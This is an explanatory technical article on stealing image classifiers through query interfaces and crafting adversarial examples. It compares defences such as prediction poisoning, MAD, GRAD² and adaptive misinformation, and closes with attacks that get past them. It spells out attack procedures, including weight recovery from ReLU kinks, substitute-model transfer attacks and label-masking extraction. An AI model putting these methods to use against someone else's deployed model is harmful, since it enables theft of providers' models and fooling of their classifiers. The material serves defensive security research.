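# Prediction poisoning and gradient masking: how they protect a model from extraction and adversarial examples, and why timing attacks get past them

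## Model extraction and adversarial examples through a query interface

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Companies that train classifiers often keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. A customer sends an image and gets back a class, usually with some measure of confidence. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft typically charge by the query and reveal neither the model's architecture nor its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

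Two kinds of attack need only this interface. Model extraction means building an approximate or exact copy of a model without being given its weights. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. An attack of either kind is query-based if it uses only chosen inputs and the model's answers. Prediction poisoning and gradient masking defend against such attacks by making the answers less useful to an attacker, but they act at different points between input and answer.

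### From input to class distribution

The image reaches the model as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 numbers. The network processes the list in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

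The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on, and they can be any numbers at all. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax converts these to the class distribution 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the model predicts A.

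The provider chooses how much of the output the customer sees. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of access, which for this query would look as follows.

| Level of access | What the query returns |
|---|---|
| Label only | A |
| Label and score | A, 0.665 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | A, 0.665; B, 0.245 |
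| All scores | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 |

White-box access goes further than all of these, because the attacker knows the architecture and the weights and can compute anything the owner can. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) uses "grey box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

### Copying a model by training on its answers

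Some attackers want a copy of a model to use or sell without paying for queries or training data. Others want to examine the copy to prepare an attack on the original. Jagielski and colleagues call these motives theft and reconnaissance. They measure the success of theft by accuracy, the share of inputs that the copy classifies correctly. For reconnaissance they use fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label, even if it is wrong.

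The easy way to copy a model is to train another network to imitate it. The attacker collects some inputs, sends them to the target model, stores the class distributions it returns, and trains a second network to produce the same distributions. This is a hostile use of distillation, which normally transfers what a large network (the teacher) has learned into a smaller one (the student). Here the target model is the teacher and the attacker's copy is the student.

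Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy, H = −Σₖ yₖ log qₖ, where y is the returned distribution and q is the student's own. Writing q out in terms of the student's logits z, and using the fact that the returned probabilities sum to one, gives

H = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ yₖ zₖ

The gradient is the direction and rate at which H changes when a logit changes. Differentiating with respect to zᵢ leaves something very simple:

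∂H/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − yᵢ

The gradient at each logit is the student's probability minus the returned probability. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the same expression with an extra factor for softened probabilities. Training pushes each logit against its gradient, and the chain rule converts these gradients into a small correction for every weight in the student.

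If the student currently answers the query above with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the gradients are −0.265, 0.105 and 0.160, so training raises the logit for A and lowers the logit for C more than the one for B. With label-only access, the attacker has to treat the target's answer as 1, 0, 0. The gradients become −0.60, 0.35 and 0.25, so training now lowers B more than C, although the target rates B as more likely. The student can still learn from labels, but it needs more of them because each one omits how the target ranks the other classes.

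*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) is the standard early demonstration of model extraction on networks of realistic size. The researchers trained four target classifiers, for everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and grades of diabetic eye disease. They then acted as an attacker who did not know the architecture, the training images or what the classes meant. They sent 60,000 random images from large public collections unrelated to the target's training set, and trained copies on the targets' predictions. The copies reached between 0.81 and 0.96 of the target's accuracy on the target's own test images. Only about one per cent of the bird classifier's 200 species appeared among the categories of ImageNet, one of the two public collections, yet the copy trained on ImageNet pictures scored 68.0 per cent against the original's 76.5. The researchers also copied a commercial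 face-analysis service for about $30 in query fees and got 0.76 to 0.82 of its performance.

Returning less detailed answers slows this kind of copying but doesn't stop it, as tests on the 256-class object classifier showed. When the classifier returned only the winning label, the copy's accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.84 of its original level. Returning two probabilities instead raised it to 0.91, and rounding every probability to two decimals lowered accuracy by about one per cent.

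Some of the attack's success probably comes from favourable conditions. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-examines the attack, which assumes an interface that returns the complete probability vector and a public pre-trained network from which to start the copy. In the four main experiments, Orekondy and colleagues started both the targets and the copies from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, so part of the resemblance may have existed before the first query. Even so, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the method as one of its two test attacks.

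A trained copy never exactly matches the original because training involves chance, including random starting weights, the random order of the data and small variations in how a graphics processor adds numbers. Jagielski and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, by extracting the same model repeatedly with different random seeds. The copies agreed on 93.4 per cent of ordinary test images, 67.1 per cent of adversarial examples and 60.2 per cent of random noise. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) repeats the 93.4 per cent as the maximum for learned copies, which generalises too far from one dataset. In the 2019 paper, a copy of a house-number classifier, trained on 4,000 of the original's answers, matched it on 97.6 per cent of test images. The sharp drop in agreement on adversarial examples and noise seems more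 likely to hold for other datasets.

### Recovering the weights themselves

The other kind of extraction solves for the weights without training. The model's outputs can't determine one exact set of weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, doubling every weight leading into a ReLU neuron, along with its bias, and halving every weight leading out of it changes no output. Neither does reordering the neurons in a layer, as long as each keeps its connections. The attacker therefore aims for any network that gives the same output as the original for every input. Jagielski and colleagues call this functionally equivalent extraction, and they built an attack that achieves it, up to rounding errors, for networks with a single hidden layer.

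Their attack exploits the kink in the ReLU. Along a straight line through the space of inputs, the logits rise or fall at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off, and at that point the rate changes abruptly. The attack goes as follows:

1. Query along a random line and locate the points where the slope breaks. Each break belongs to one neuron.
2. At each break, nudge the input in one direction after another and measure the jump in slope. The jump along a given input is proportional to that neuron's weight on that input, so the ratios of the jumps give the ratios of the weights.
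3. Settle the remaining plus and minus signs with further queries.
4. With the first layer known, solve for the second by least squares, which is ordinary linear algebra.

For handwritten-digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters, the recovered network gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters, the labels differed on two images. Recovering the networks took from about 150,000 to about 1.2 million queries.

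The attack needs logits at full 64-bit precision because it subtracts nearly equal values. According to the authors, perturbing the probabilities, withholding some of them or returning only the label would each stop it. Approximate copying degrades gradually under the same measures. Depth also limited the attack, because an attacker can't easily tell which layer of a deeper network a break comes from. However, Oliynyk and colleagues list later recovery attacks on deep ReLU networks.

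### Fooling a model, directly or through a copy

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) illustrates adversarial examples with an original and an altered photograph of a stop sign. The two look identical to a person, but a neural network classifies the altered one as a yield sign. Formally, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an input x such that the model gives x + δ a different class from x.

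With white-box access, an attacker can construct adversarial examples fairly easily. The chain rule, which is used in training to calculate how to adjust the weights, can also be used to calculate how each pixel affects the loss while the weights stay fixed. The attacker shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats this if one step is not enough. Each shift is too small to see, but the combined effect across many pixels can change the model's prediction.

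An attacker who sees only probabilities can estimate the same slopes by brightening one pixel a little, querying again, and measuring how far the probability of the correct class moved. This takes one extra query per input number, or about 150,000 for the image described earlier, though cleverer schemes need fewer. All of these methods require changes in probability that the attacker can see. With label-only access, nearly every small change returns the same label, so the attacker learns something only from inputs that are almost on the boundary between two classes.

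An attacker who can't see a model's gradients can train a copy and use the copy's gradients instead. Papernot and colleagues assumed label-only access. They had the target label a handful of inputs, for instance ten images of each digit, and trained a rough substitute on the result. For each input, they used the substitute's gradients to find a direction in which its output was changing quickly, took a step that way, and sent the new point to the target for labelling. Each round roughly doubled the training set and concentrated it where the boundary was likely to lie. They then ran a white-box attack on the substitute and sent the resulting adversarial examples to the target. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24 per cent of them, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19 and 88.94 per cent. The services had trained these models automatically for the researchers'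 own accounts, so the figures don't measure the weakness of any product in public use.

Researchers call this effect transfer. Papernot and colleagues attribute it to the two models having similar class boundaries. They found that the gradients of the substitute and target were correlated, so a step that moves an input across one model's boundary tends to move it across the other's. Adversarial examples can transfer even from quite a poor copy. In Oliynyk and colleagues' table of published results, the substitute attack has label agreement of only 61 to 89 per cent but transfer rates of 96 to 97 per cent. A better copy does help, though. When Jagielski and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on their directly recovered networks, every one also fooled the original.

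An attacker who extracts a copy of a model can use it to craft adversarial examples against the original. To block this attack, a defence has to degrade the copy as well as distort the gradients the attacker can measure on the original.

### Where the defences act, and where running time comes from

In prediction poisoning, the provider alters the network's class distribution after the softmax and before returning it. The returned distribution y appears directly in the student's gradient, qᵢ − yᵢ, so the provider has some control over the direction in which the student's weights move. The difficulty for the provider is that honest customers receive the same y.

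Gradient masking acts earlier, on the model itself. The provider trains the network so that its output hardly changes, or changes misleadingly, when an input changes slightly. This makes the gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the class boundaries about as close to ordinary inputs as before. The standard example is defensive distillation, in which the provider trains the model on another model's softened probabilities.

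Both defences concern the model's output, but computing that output also takes time, draws power, emits radiation and occupies memory, and any of these may vary with the weights or the input. Information that leaks in this way forms a side channel. Side channels matter for extraction because the known limits on it assume an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs. Jagielski and colleagues prove that for some networks the number of queries needed for functionally equivalent extraction grows exponentially with the network's width, but they add that this result no longer holds once the attacker can observe anything else. They cite earlier work that recovered weights from a microprocessor's power consumption.

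Side-channel attacks usually require more access than a query interface provides. Oliynyk and colleagues define them by hardware or software access to the machine that runs the model, which a remote customer does not have. Running time is a partial exception because anyone who sends a query can time the reply, though network delays make the measurement less precise.

Whether a timing attack works as well on a defended model as on an undefended one has to be measured. Poisoning changes numbers that the network has already finished computing, and masking changes the weights but not the sequence of multiplications and additions. This suggests that neither defence should affect what an attacker can learn from running time. However, the changed weights may cause a given input to activate different neurons and take a different time, and poisoning is itself a computation that adds to the time an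 observer measures.

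## How prediction poisoning changes the probabilities a model returns

The earliest defences against copying only withheld detail from the class distribution. Later ones return a full distribution but alter it, first by adding noise and then by making changes calculated to push the student model's weights in an unhelpful direction.

Researchers measure the harm to honest customers in two ways. One is the accuracy of the defended model, which depends only on which class has the highest probability. The other is the L1 distance between the clean answer y and the altered answer ỹ, which adds up the changes over all classes:

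‖ỹ − y‖₁ = Σₖ |ỹₖ − yₖ|

The distance is 0 for an unchanged answer and can't exceed 2. For example, changing (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives a distance of 0.2 and doesn't affect the accuracy.

### Withholding detail

A provider can round the probabilities or return only the k largest. Both measures keep the top class, and neither stopped Knockoff Nets, the copying attack described above. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) tested the extreme case, in which the provider returns only the top label. Against 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries, this lowered a copied classifier's accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The largest drop was 23.4 points, for a classifier of 200 bird species, presumably because the ranking of the other classes carries more information when there are 200 classes.

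Companies have nevertheless used truncation. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, report that the OpenAI API and AI21 Studio, two language-model services, cut their answers to 2 per cent and 0.03 per cent of the available probabilities, respectively. They object that this deprives honest customers of useful predictions and makes the models harder for outsiders to examine. They argue that a provider could return more information if poisoning made it harder to train on.

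### Random noise and the reverse sigmoid

Adding random noise to the probabilities does not reliably protect a model. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, tested several kinds of noise on five image datasets and one set of film reviews. Their attacker knew the target's architecture, had unlabelled examples of the right kind, and could make 19,200 queries.

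On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, uniform noise changed the service's top class so often that the service agreed with the clean model on only 60 per cent of images. The copy trained on those noisy answers agreed with the clean model on 98 per cent. Random errors have no consistent direction, so they largely cancel over thousands of training examples, but not for a customer who asks about one image.

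The researchers also tried noise that preserved the ranking of the classes, which kept the service's labels intact. Its effect on the copy varied widely between datasets. The copy's agreement with the clean model was 0.46 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST it was 0.95, no lower than without a defence.

Their own proposal, the reverse sigmoid, replaces the random noise with a fixed function of each probability. They started from a student that has already copied the target perfectly and asked which change to the answer would raise its cross-entropy most. The best change lowers the likeliest class and raises the unlikely ones. To approximate it without losing all meaning in the probabilities, they return

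ỹⱼ = α · [ yⱼ − β · ( s(γ · s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½ ) ]

Here s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and s⁻¹(y) = log(y/(1 − y)) is its inverse. The provider chooses β, which sets the size of the change, and γ, which controls its shape. The factor α rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1.

With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the answer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.58, 0.24, 0.18). A much more confident answer, (0.99, 0.009, 0.001), becomes (0.59, 0.18, 0.23). The top class stays on top in both, but its probability is now almost the same in the two answers, and in the second the other two classes have switched order. Neither an attacker nor a customer who sees 0.59 can easily tell whether the model was nearly certain or only fairly confident.

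With this defence, the copies' agreement with the clean model fell by 0.24 to 0.46 across all six datasets. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.82 to 0.40, while the service's accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.73. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.48 to 0.02 with no loss of accuracy for the service, although that target was already right on only 43 per cent of images. The defence works better on good models because they give more confident answers, which the formula changes most. Among four CIFAR-10 targets, the attacker lost 37 points of accuracy when stealing the most accurate one and one point when stealing the least accurate.

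The distortion is severe. On MNIST, each class's probability changed by 0.17 on average, which adds up to an L1 distance of 1.7 over the ten classes. Replacing a fully confident answer with a flat 0.1 for every class would give an L1 distance of 1.8.

Lee and colleagues aimed to make training on labels alone the attacker's best option. They did not expect to stop copying altogether, because an attacker can always discard the probabilities and train on labels if the defence never changes the top class. The number of extra queries this takes varied with the task. On MNIST, a copy trained on clean probabilities reached 97 per cent agreement from 300 images, whereas a copy trained on labels needed 19,200 images to reach 96 per cent, which is the source of the "64 times" in their abstract. On CIFAR-10, labels required only four times as many queries.

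### Turning the student's gradient

The reverse sigmoid applies the same formula to every query, regardless of how the student learns. A provider can damage the student more with a smaller change to the probabilities by working out how each answer would shift the student's weights.

Suppose the clean answer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for classes A, B and C, and the student is still untrained and gives each class one third. Its gradient at the logits, q − y, is

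(−0.367, 0.133, 0.233)

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit for A and lowers the other two, C most of all. Now suppose the provider returns (0.50, 0.01, 0.49) instead. The gradient becomes

(−0.167, 0.323, −0.157)

The logit for C now rises almost as fast as the one for A. The angle θ between the two gradients follows from the usual formula, which divides their dot product by the product of their lengths:

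cos θ = 0.0677 / (0.4546 × 0.3961) ≈ 0.376, so θ ≈ 68°

The top class is still A, so a customer who reads only the label sees no change. But the returned probabilities make A and C look about equally likely, although the model originally assigned C the lowest probability of the three. The L1 distance between the original and returned probabilities is 0.78.

Orekondy and colleagues turned this idea into a defence called Maximizing Angular Deviation, or MAD. It measures the angle in the space of the student's weights, where the changes actually happen, and not at the logits. Let G be a table with one row per class and one column per weight, in which each entry is the rate at which the logarithm of that class's probability changes with that weight. Training on an answer y then pushes the weights in the direction Gᵀy. MAD looks for the answer ỹ that maximises

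‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

Both terms have length one, so this quantity equals 2(1 − cos θ) and grows with the angle θ between the two directions. The entries of ỹ must be probabilities that sum to one, and the provider sets an upper limit ε on the L1 distance between ỹ and y.

The provider doesn't have the attacker's network, so it can't compute the real G. Instead, MAD computes G for every query on a stand-in called a surrogate. Orekondy and colleagues found that a surrogate with random weights gave better protection than partly trained ones that were right on about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of test images. They suggest this is because a network with a high loss supplies stronger gradients.

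Ordinary gradient methods often got stuck in poor solutions to the maximisation, so MAD takes a shortcut. The possible answers form a geometric shape called the probability simplex. With three classes it is a triangle, and each corner stands for complete certainty about one class. The calculation has two steps:

1. Try every corner and keep the one, y*, that turns the student's direction furthest from the clean direction.
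2. Move from the clean answer along a straight line towards that corner, ỹ = (1 − a)y + a·y*, as far as the budget allows.

If we treat the logits in the example as the student's only weights, the corners for A, B and C turn the gradient by about 9, 111 and 129 degrees. MAD therefore moves the returned probabilities towards the corner for C. With a budget of 0.78, it returns (0.397, 0.113, 0.490). This turns the gradient by 83 degrees, but it also makes C the most probable class, so an honest customer would get a wrong label.

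A variant called MAD-argmax avoids this by searching only the part of the simplex where the original top class still has the highest probability or ties for it. When A is the top class, the corners of that region are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The third is the most useful here, and moving towards it within the same budget gives (0.505, 0.005, 0.490), almost the answer in the worked example. Keeping the label reduces the deviation by about 15 degrees and gives the attacker correct labels to train on.

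### What MAD achieved

Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against four attacks with 50,000 queries each. Knockoff Nets was the strongest attack. On the digit classifier, MAD cut the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1 to 69.8 per cent, while lowering the service's own accuracy by less than one point. Against an attack that generates its queries by altering a few seed images, it cut the copy's accuracy from 87.3 to 35.7 per cent. On the bird classifier, the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets copy fell from 65.1 to 41.9 per cent, and the service's own accuracy fell by two points.

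For the same protection, MAD usually changed the probabilities less than the reverse sigmoid did. Reducing the digit copy's accuracy to below 80 per cent took an L1 distance of 0.95 with MAD and about 1.5 with either the reverse sigmoid or random noise. The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Protection was poor when the researchers replaced the calculated corner with a random one. It was only slightly better when they ignored the surrogate's gradients and maximised the angle between the probability vectors themselves.

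The gradients turned less than the three-class example might suggest. On CIFAR-10, when the defender knew all the attacker's weights and used budgets near 1, the average deviation was 24.9 degrees. At that angle the student still improves, but more slowly. With the maximum budget of 2, the average rose to 114.7 degrees and the student's test loss went up during training. When the defender didn't know the attacker's weights, the average at the same budget was 76.5 degrees.

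In their abstract, the researchers claim that their defence multiplied the error rate of the attacker's copy by up to 85. They don't say which dataset, attack or budget produced this figure, but the undefended copy must have been wrong on less than 1.2 per cent of test images, because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Of the 24 undefended copies whose accuracy they list, only the Knockoff Nets copy of the digit classifier was that accurate, with an error rate of 0.9 per cent.

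Multiplying an error of 0.9 per cent by 85 gives about 76 per cent. The fall to 69.8 per cent accuracy, the strongest result given explicitly for this copy, multiplies the error by about 34. Such ratios depend heavily on the initial error. On the bird classifier, MAD reduced accuracy by 23 points but multiplied the error by only 1.7.

MAD is slow because computing G takes one backward pass through the surrogate for every class. On the researchers' hardware, the time per prediction rose from 0.9 to 6.5 milliseconds for the ten-class digit model and from 4.9 to 816 milliseconds for a model with 256 classes. A smaller surrogate cut the 816 milliseconds to about 300.

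### What gradient redirection solves exactly

MAD's shortcut has a weakness in its second step. The best corner may be a good place to aim, but nothing guarantees that the best answer within the budget lies on the straight line towards it. Mazeika and colleagues changed the objective so that they could find the best answer exactly. Their method, gradient redirection, picks a target direction z in the space of weights and maximises how far the student's update points that way:

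maximise zᵀGᵀỹ

As before, ỹ must be a valid distribution within L1 distance ε of y. The objective here is linear in ỹ, whereas the angle in MAD's objective is nonlinear because it involves dividing by ‖Gᵀỹ‖. Each unit of probability placed on class k adds a fixed amount, the k-th entry of Gz, to the objective.

To solve this, the provider sorts the classes by value and moves ε/2 of probability to the most valuable class. It takes this amount from the least valuable class first, then from the next one if the first runs out. The transfer stops early if the most valuable class reaches probability 1. Moving the full ε/2 changes the distribution by exactly ε in L1 distance. Mazeika and colleagues prove that no other answer within the budget scores higher. The sorting takes time proportional to n log n for n classes.

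To compare this with MAD, we can point z directly opposite to the clean update. In the three-class example, the values for A, B and C are then −0.367, 0.133 and 0.233. Gradient redirection moves 0.39 of probability from A to C. MAD moves the probabilities along a straight line, so it also reduces B's probability, although B is more useful to the defender than A.

| Answer returned | How the provider chose it | Top class | Turn of the gradient |
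|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Clean | A | 0° |
| 0.50, 0.01, 0.49 | Worked example, keeps the label | A | 68° |
| 0.397, 0.113, 0.490 | MAD | C | 83° |
| 0.31, 0.20, 0.49 | Gradient redirection | C | 107° |

All three altered answers are at an L1 distance of 0.78 from the clean one. Although gradient redirection is not designed to maximise the angle, it produces a larger angle than MAD here, and Mazeika and colleagues found the same when they compared the two methods on networks.

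The new objective also takes less computation. The provider needs only the product Gz, which has one number per class, rather than the full table G. It can compute Gz with two rounds of backpropagation, the second through the first. This takes about as much computation as three extra forward passes, regardless of the number of classes.

The complete defence, GRAD², adds two changes. The deviations that MAD calculates separately for each query can point in opposite directions and partly cancel during training. GRAD² uses the same z for every query so that the deviations add up. It sets z to a vector of ones, though any other fixed direction would be just as meaningful. It also trains the surrogate on the attacker's own queries, stopping after ten passes through them. Mazeika and colleagues found that this training made the defence stronger, contrary to the earlier preference for random weights.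 The experiments assume that the attacker sends all the queries in one batch before training starts. A real service would have to keep updating the surrogate as queries arrive, without knowing which ones came from an attacker.

The tests covered attackers whose images resembled the target's training data and attackers whose images did not. In the first group, the attacker of a CIFAR-10 classifier sent about 184,000 ImageNet pictures from matching classes, and a copy of the undefended model was wrong on 9 per cent of test images. When the defender accepted one extra point of error on its own predictions, GRAD² raised the copy's error to 16.4 per cent and MAD raised it to 12.6. For CIFAR-100, with about 162,000 queries, a copy of the undefended model was 64.5 per cent accurate, and GRAD² reduced that to 56.6 when the defender accepted the same extra error. GRAD² did better than the other defences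 at most budgets, but an attacker who loses seven or eight points still has a usable copy.

The provider can choose any z, so it can also steer a copy towards goals other than making it fail. With full access to the attacker's network, the researchers made copies assign unusually high probability to a chosen label for a secret image, which could later serve as evidence of theft. They did not show this for an attacker whose network the provider can't see.

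### Poisoning only the suspicious queries

All of these active methods alter every answer, so the changes must stay small enough for honest customers to tolerate. If the provider could tell which queries came from an attacker, it could answer those with nonsense and leave its answers to all other queries unaltered.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, try to tell them apart by the model's confidence. An attacker without access to the right kind of data sends substitutes, such as pictures of cats to a classifier of dog breeds, and the model tends to be less sure about these. The researchers strengthen the tendency by training the model to give flat distributions on a collection of unrelated images. They also train a second network, the misinformation model, to assign low probability to the correct class. The service returns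 a mixture of the two:

ỹ = (1 − α)·f(x) + α·f̂(x), with α = 1/(1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

Here f is the real model, f̂ is the misinformation model, y_max is the highest probability in the real answer, and τ is a threshold. They set ν to 1,000, so the mixture changes almost completely from one model to the other at τ. With τ = 0.8, an answer with a top probability of 0.81 is returned almost unchanged, and one with 0.79 comes almost entirely from the misinformation model.

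The defence lowered the accuracy of Knockoff Nets copies, again made with 50,000 queries, by up to 40 points, while the service's own accuracy fell by less than half a point. On a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, it reduced the copy's accuracy to 14.3 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent under MAD. But in that comparison both defences also lowered the service's accuracy, from 98.2 per cent to about 91 per cent.

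Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute the gap to the similarity between MAD's altered answers and the clean ones. For digits and flowers, they could raise MAD's budget until the service got every answer wrong, and the copy still reached nearly 50 per cent accuracy. The misinformation model's answers don't depend on the real model's, so they reveal less about it. The extra network adds less computation than one more prediction would.

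Adaptive Misinformation gives deliberately wrong answers to anyone who sends an unusual or difficult picture, including honest customers, who may most need an honest statement of uncertainty. The protection also depends on the attacker sending the wrong kind of data. When Mazeika and colleagues tested it with ImageNet pictures from the right classes, it raised the error of the CIFAR-10 copy only from about 9 to 10.4 per cent, while lowering the service's own accuracy by one point. It did much better on bird species, where it roughly matched GRAD².

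Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, judge a run of queries from the same account together, since a single honest query can look stranger than a single hostile one. Their defence goes through these steps:

1. Before launch, record the average and the spread of the network's internal features for each class in the training data.
2. For each account, keep the features of its most recent 16 or 32 queries and sort them by predicted class.
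3. For each of these classes, measure how far the account's average and spread lie from the recorded ones, and add up the distances, giving more weight to classes with more queries.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, return a random answer. Otherwise return the clean one.

Before measuring, the detector also shifts each query's features slightly towards the averages of the classes to which the model gives higher probabilities. This makes it less likely to mistake honest pictures for hostile ones when their background or resolution differs from the training data. With a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of honest queries, it accepted fewer than 5 per cent of hostile ones on each of five classifiers. The figure stayed below 6 per cent when the honest pictures came from a different collection than the training data.

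The copies' accuracy fell close to the level of guessing. With 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copy fell from 87.1 to 12.4 per cent, where guessing would give 10. A CIFAR-100 copy fell from 49.3 to 3.2 per cent, and a flower copy, trained on 15,620 queries, from 82.4 to 6.9. Random answers also work against attackers who use only labels, whereas poisoning that preserves the top class does not. In one such attack, the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy fell from 89.0 to 10.2 per cent.

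Mei and colleagues report that the service's accuracy falls by less than 0.1 per cent at worst, but in their own results it falls from 74.53 to 74.16 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 99.25 to 98.97 per cent on MNIST. These losses are still small, and the defence adds less than 5 milliseconds per query.

The window for a new account starts out full of training images so that honest new users get good answers. An attacker could exploit this by spreading queries over many accounts. Mei and colleagues estimate that this would take thousands of accounts, based on six million queries for Knockoff Nets, a hundred times more than the attack used in their own experiments.

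### How much protection a fixed cost buys

The original papers on these defences use different datasets and budgets, so their results can't be compared directly. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues, 2023) compares several defences under the same limits of at most one extra point of error for the service and an L1 distance of at most 0.9. The attacker used Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries. The table gives the accuracy of the copies, converted from error rates, and the average time per query for the CIFAR-10 model.

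| Defence | CIFAR-10 copy | House-number copy | Bird copy | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 69.1% | 38.9% | 0.10 ms |
| Reverse sigmoid | 80.8% | 48.9% | 16.2% | 0.10 ms |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 80.1% | 41.7% | 11.1% | 0.14 ms |
| MAD | 78.5% | 59.6% | 22.9% | 58.02 ms |
| GRAD² | 78.4% | 56.3% | 18.0% | 4.09 ms |
| Deception | 78.1% | 40.3% | 14.4% | 0.11 ms |

Deception, Khaled and colleagues' own method, needs no surrogate and keeps the average distortion down by applying the reverse sigmoid only to answers whose top probability exceeds a threshold. They had an interest in its success, but the differences among the older defences are still informative.

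The choice of task mattered more than the choice of defence. Every method cut the copy's accuracy by at least 40 per cent on birds, but none cut it by more than four points on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, the attacker used CIFAR-100 pictures, which come from the same source, and labels alone are nearly enough to copy a ten-class model. Optimising the direction of the gradient didn't reliably make a defence stronger. MAD and GRAD², which do this, beat the reverse sigmoid on CIFAR-10 but did worse than it on house numbers and birds.

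The two optimised methods are also far slower. On CIFAR-100, MAD took 499 milliseconds per query and GRAD² took 22, compared with 0.09 for the undefended model. Anyone who times the replies could notice delays of that size.

The ranking also depends on which harm to honest customers the provider measures. The reverse sigmoid looks excellent if the provider measures only lost accuracy, because it can flatten the distribution drastically before any label changes. Mazeika and colleagues left it out of their accuracy comparison because this flattening pushed its L1 distance above 1. When they limited the distance to 0.5, the reverse sigmoid raised the error of the CIFAR-10 copy from about 9 to only 9.3 per cent, while GRAD² raised it to 15.5 per cent.

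The reverse sigmoid would not affect a customer who uses only the labels, for example to sort holiday photographs. But Khaled and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that acts only when the model's confidence passes a set level. If the model computed a probability of 0.99 and the vehicle received 0.59, a correct label could be as useless as a wrong one.

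## Extraction attacks that get past prediction poisoning

An attacker who suspects that a provider has altered the probabilities can ignore them and train on the top class alone. In the three-class example above, the poisoned answer (0.50, 0.01, 0.49) turned the student's gradient 68 degrees from the clean direction. A student that keeps only the label A trains on (1, 0, 0) instead, which turns the gradient only about 9 degrees. Poisoning that never changes the top class can therefore make copying harder but can't prevent it.

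The accuracy an attacker loses by training on labels alone depends on the task. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries against four image classifiers in *ModelGuard*. On 256 kinds of object, a copy trained on labels reached 72.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.0 for one trained on clean probabilities. On 200 bird species the figures were 49.1 and 71.3, and on CIFAR-10 they were 83.5 and 87.3.

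The researchers also tested MAD with a budget of 1 and a fixed top class. An attacker who switched from MAD's probabilities to labels gained six points on the objects and almost nothing on birds or CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the attacker lost four points by switching, so the poisoned probabilities there must still have contained useful information.

### Getting more out of each label

*Black-Box Dissector* (Wang et al., 2021) describes an attack that assumes label-only access and tries to recover the information that labels leave out. In one example, a bird classifier labels a photograph as Anna's hummingbird with a probability of 0.136. The runner-up, the common yellowthroat, has a probability of 0.117, and a different part of the picture supports it. The label reveals only the hummingbird, but if the attacker covers the hummingbird-like part and queries the model again, it may return "yellowthroat".

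The attack repeats these steps until the queries run out:

1. Send a batch of pictures to the target and train a rough copy on the labels.
2. For each picture, use the copy's gradients to map which parts support the winning class.
3. Cover a rectangle with random pixels, choosing its position at random but favouring the parts that the map highlights. Do this several times and keep the version that lowers the copy's confidence in the original label most.
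4. Send the target those covered pictures on which the copy is most confident, and train on the new labels as well.
5. Take some unlabelled pictures, cover random parts of each one several times, and average the copy's own answers over the versions. Use these averages as extra training targets.

If the target's label changes in step 4, the attacker has learned a second class for that picture. If the label stays the same, the copy was probably relying on the wrong part of the picture, and training on both versions helps to correct this. Step 5 uses no queries and is meant to stop the copy from memorising a limited set of labels, some of them wrong.

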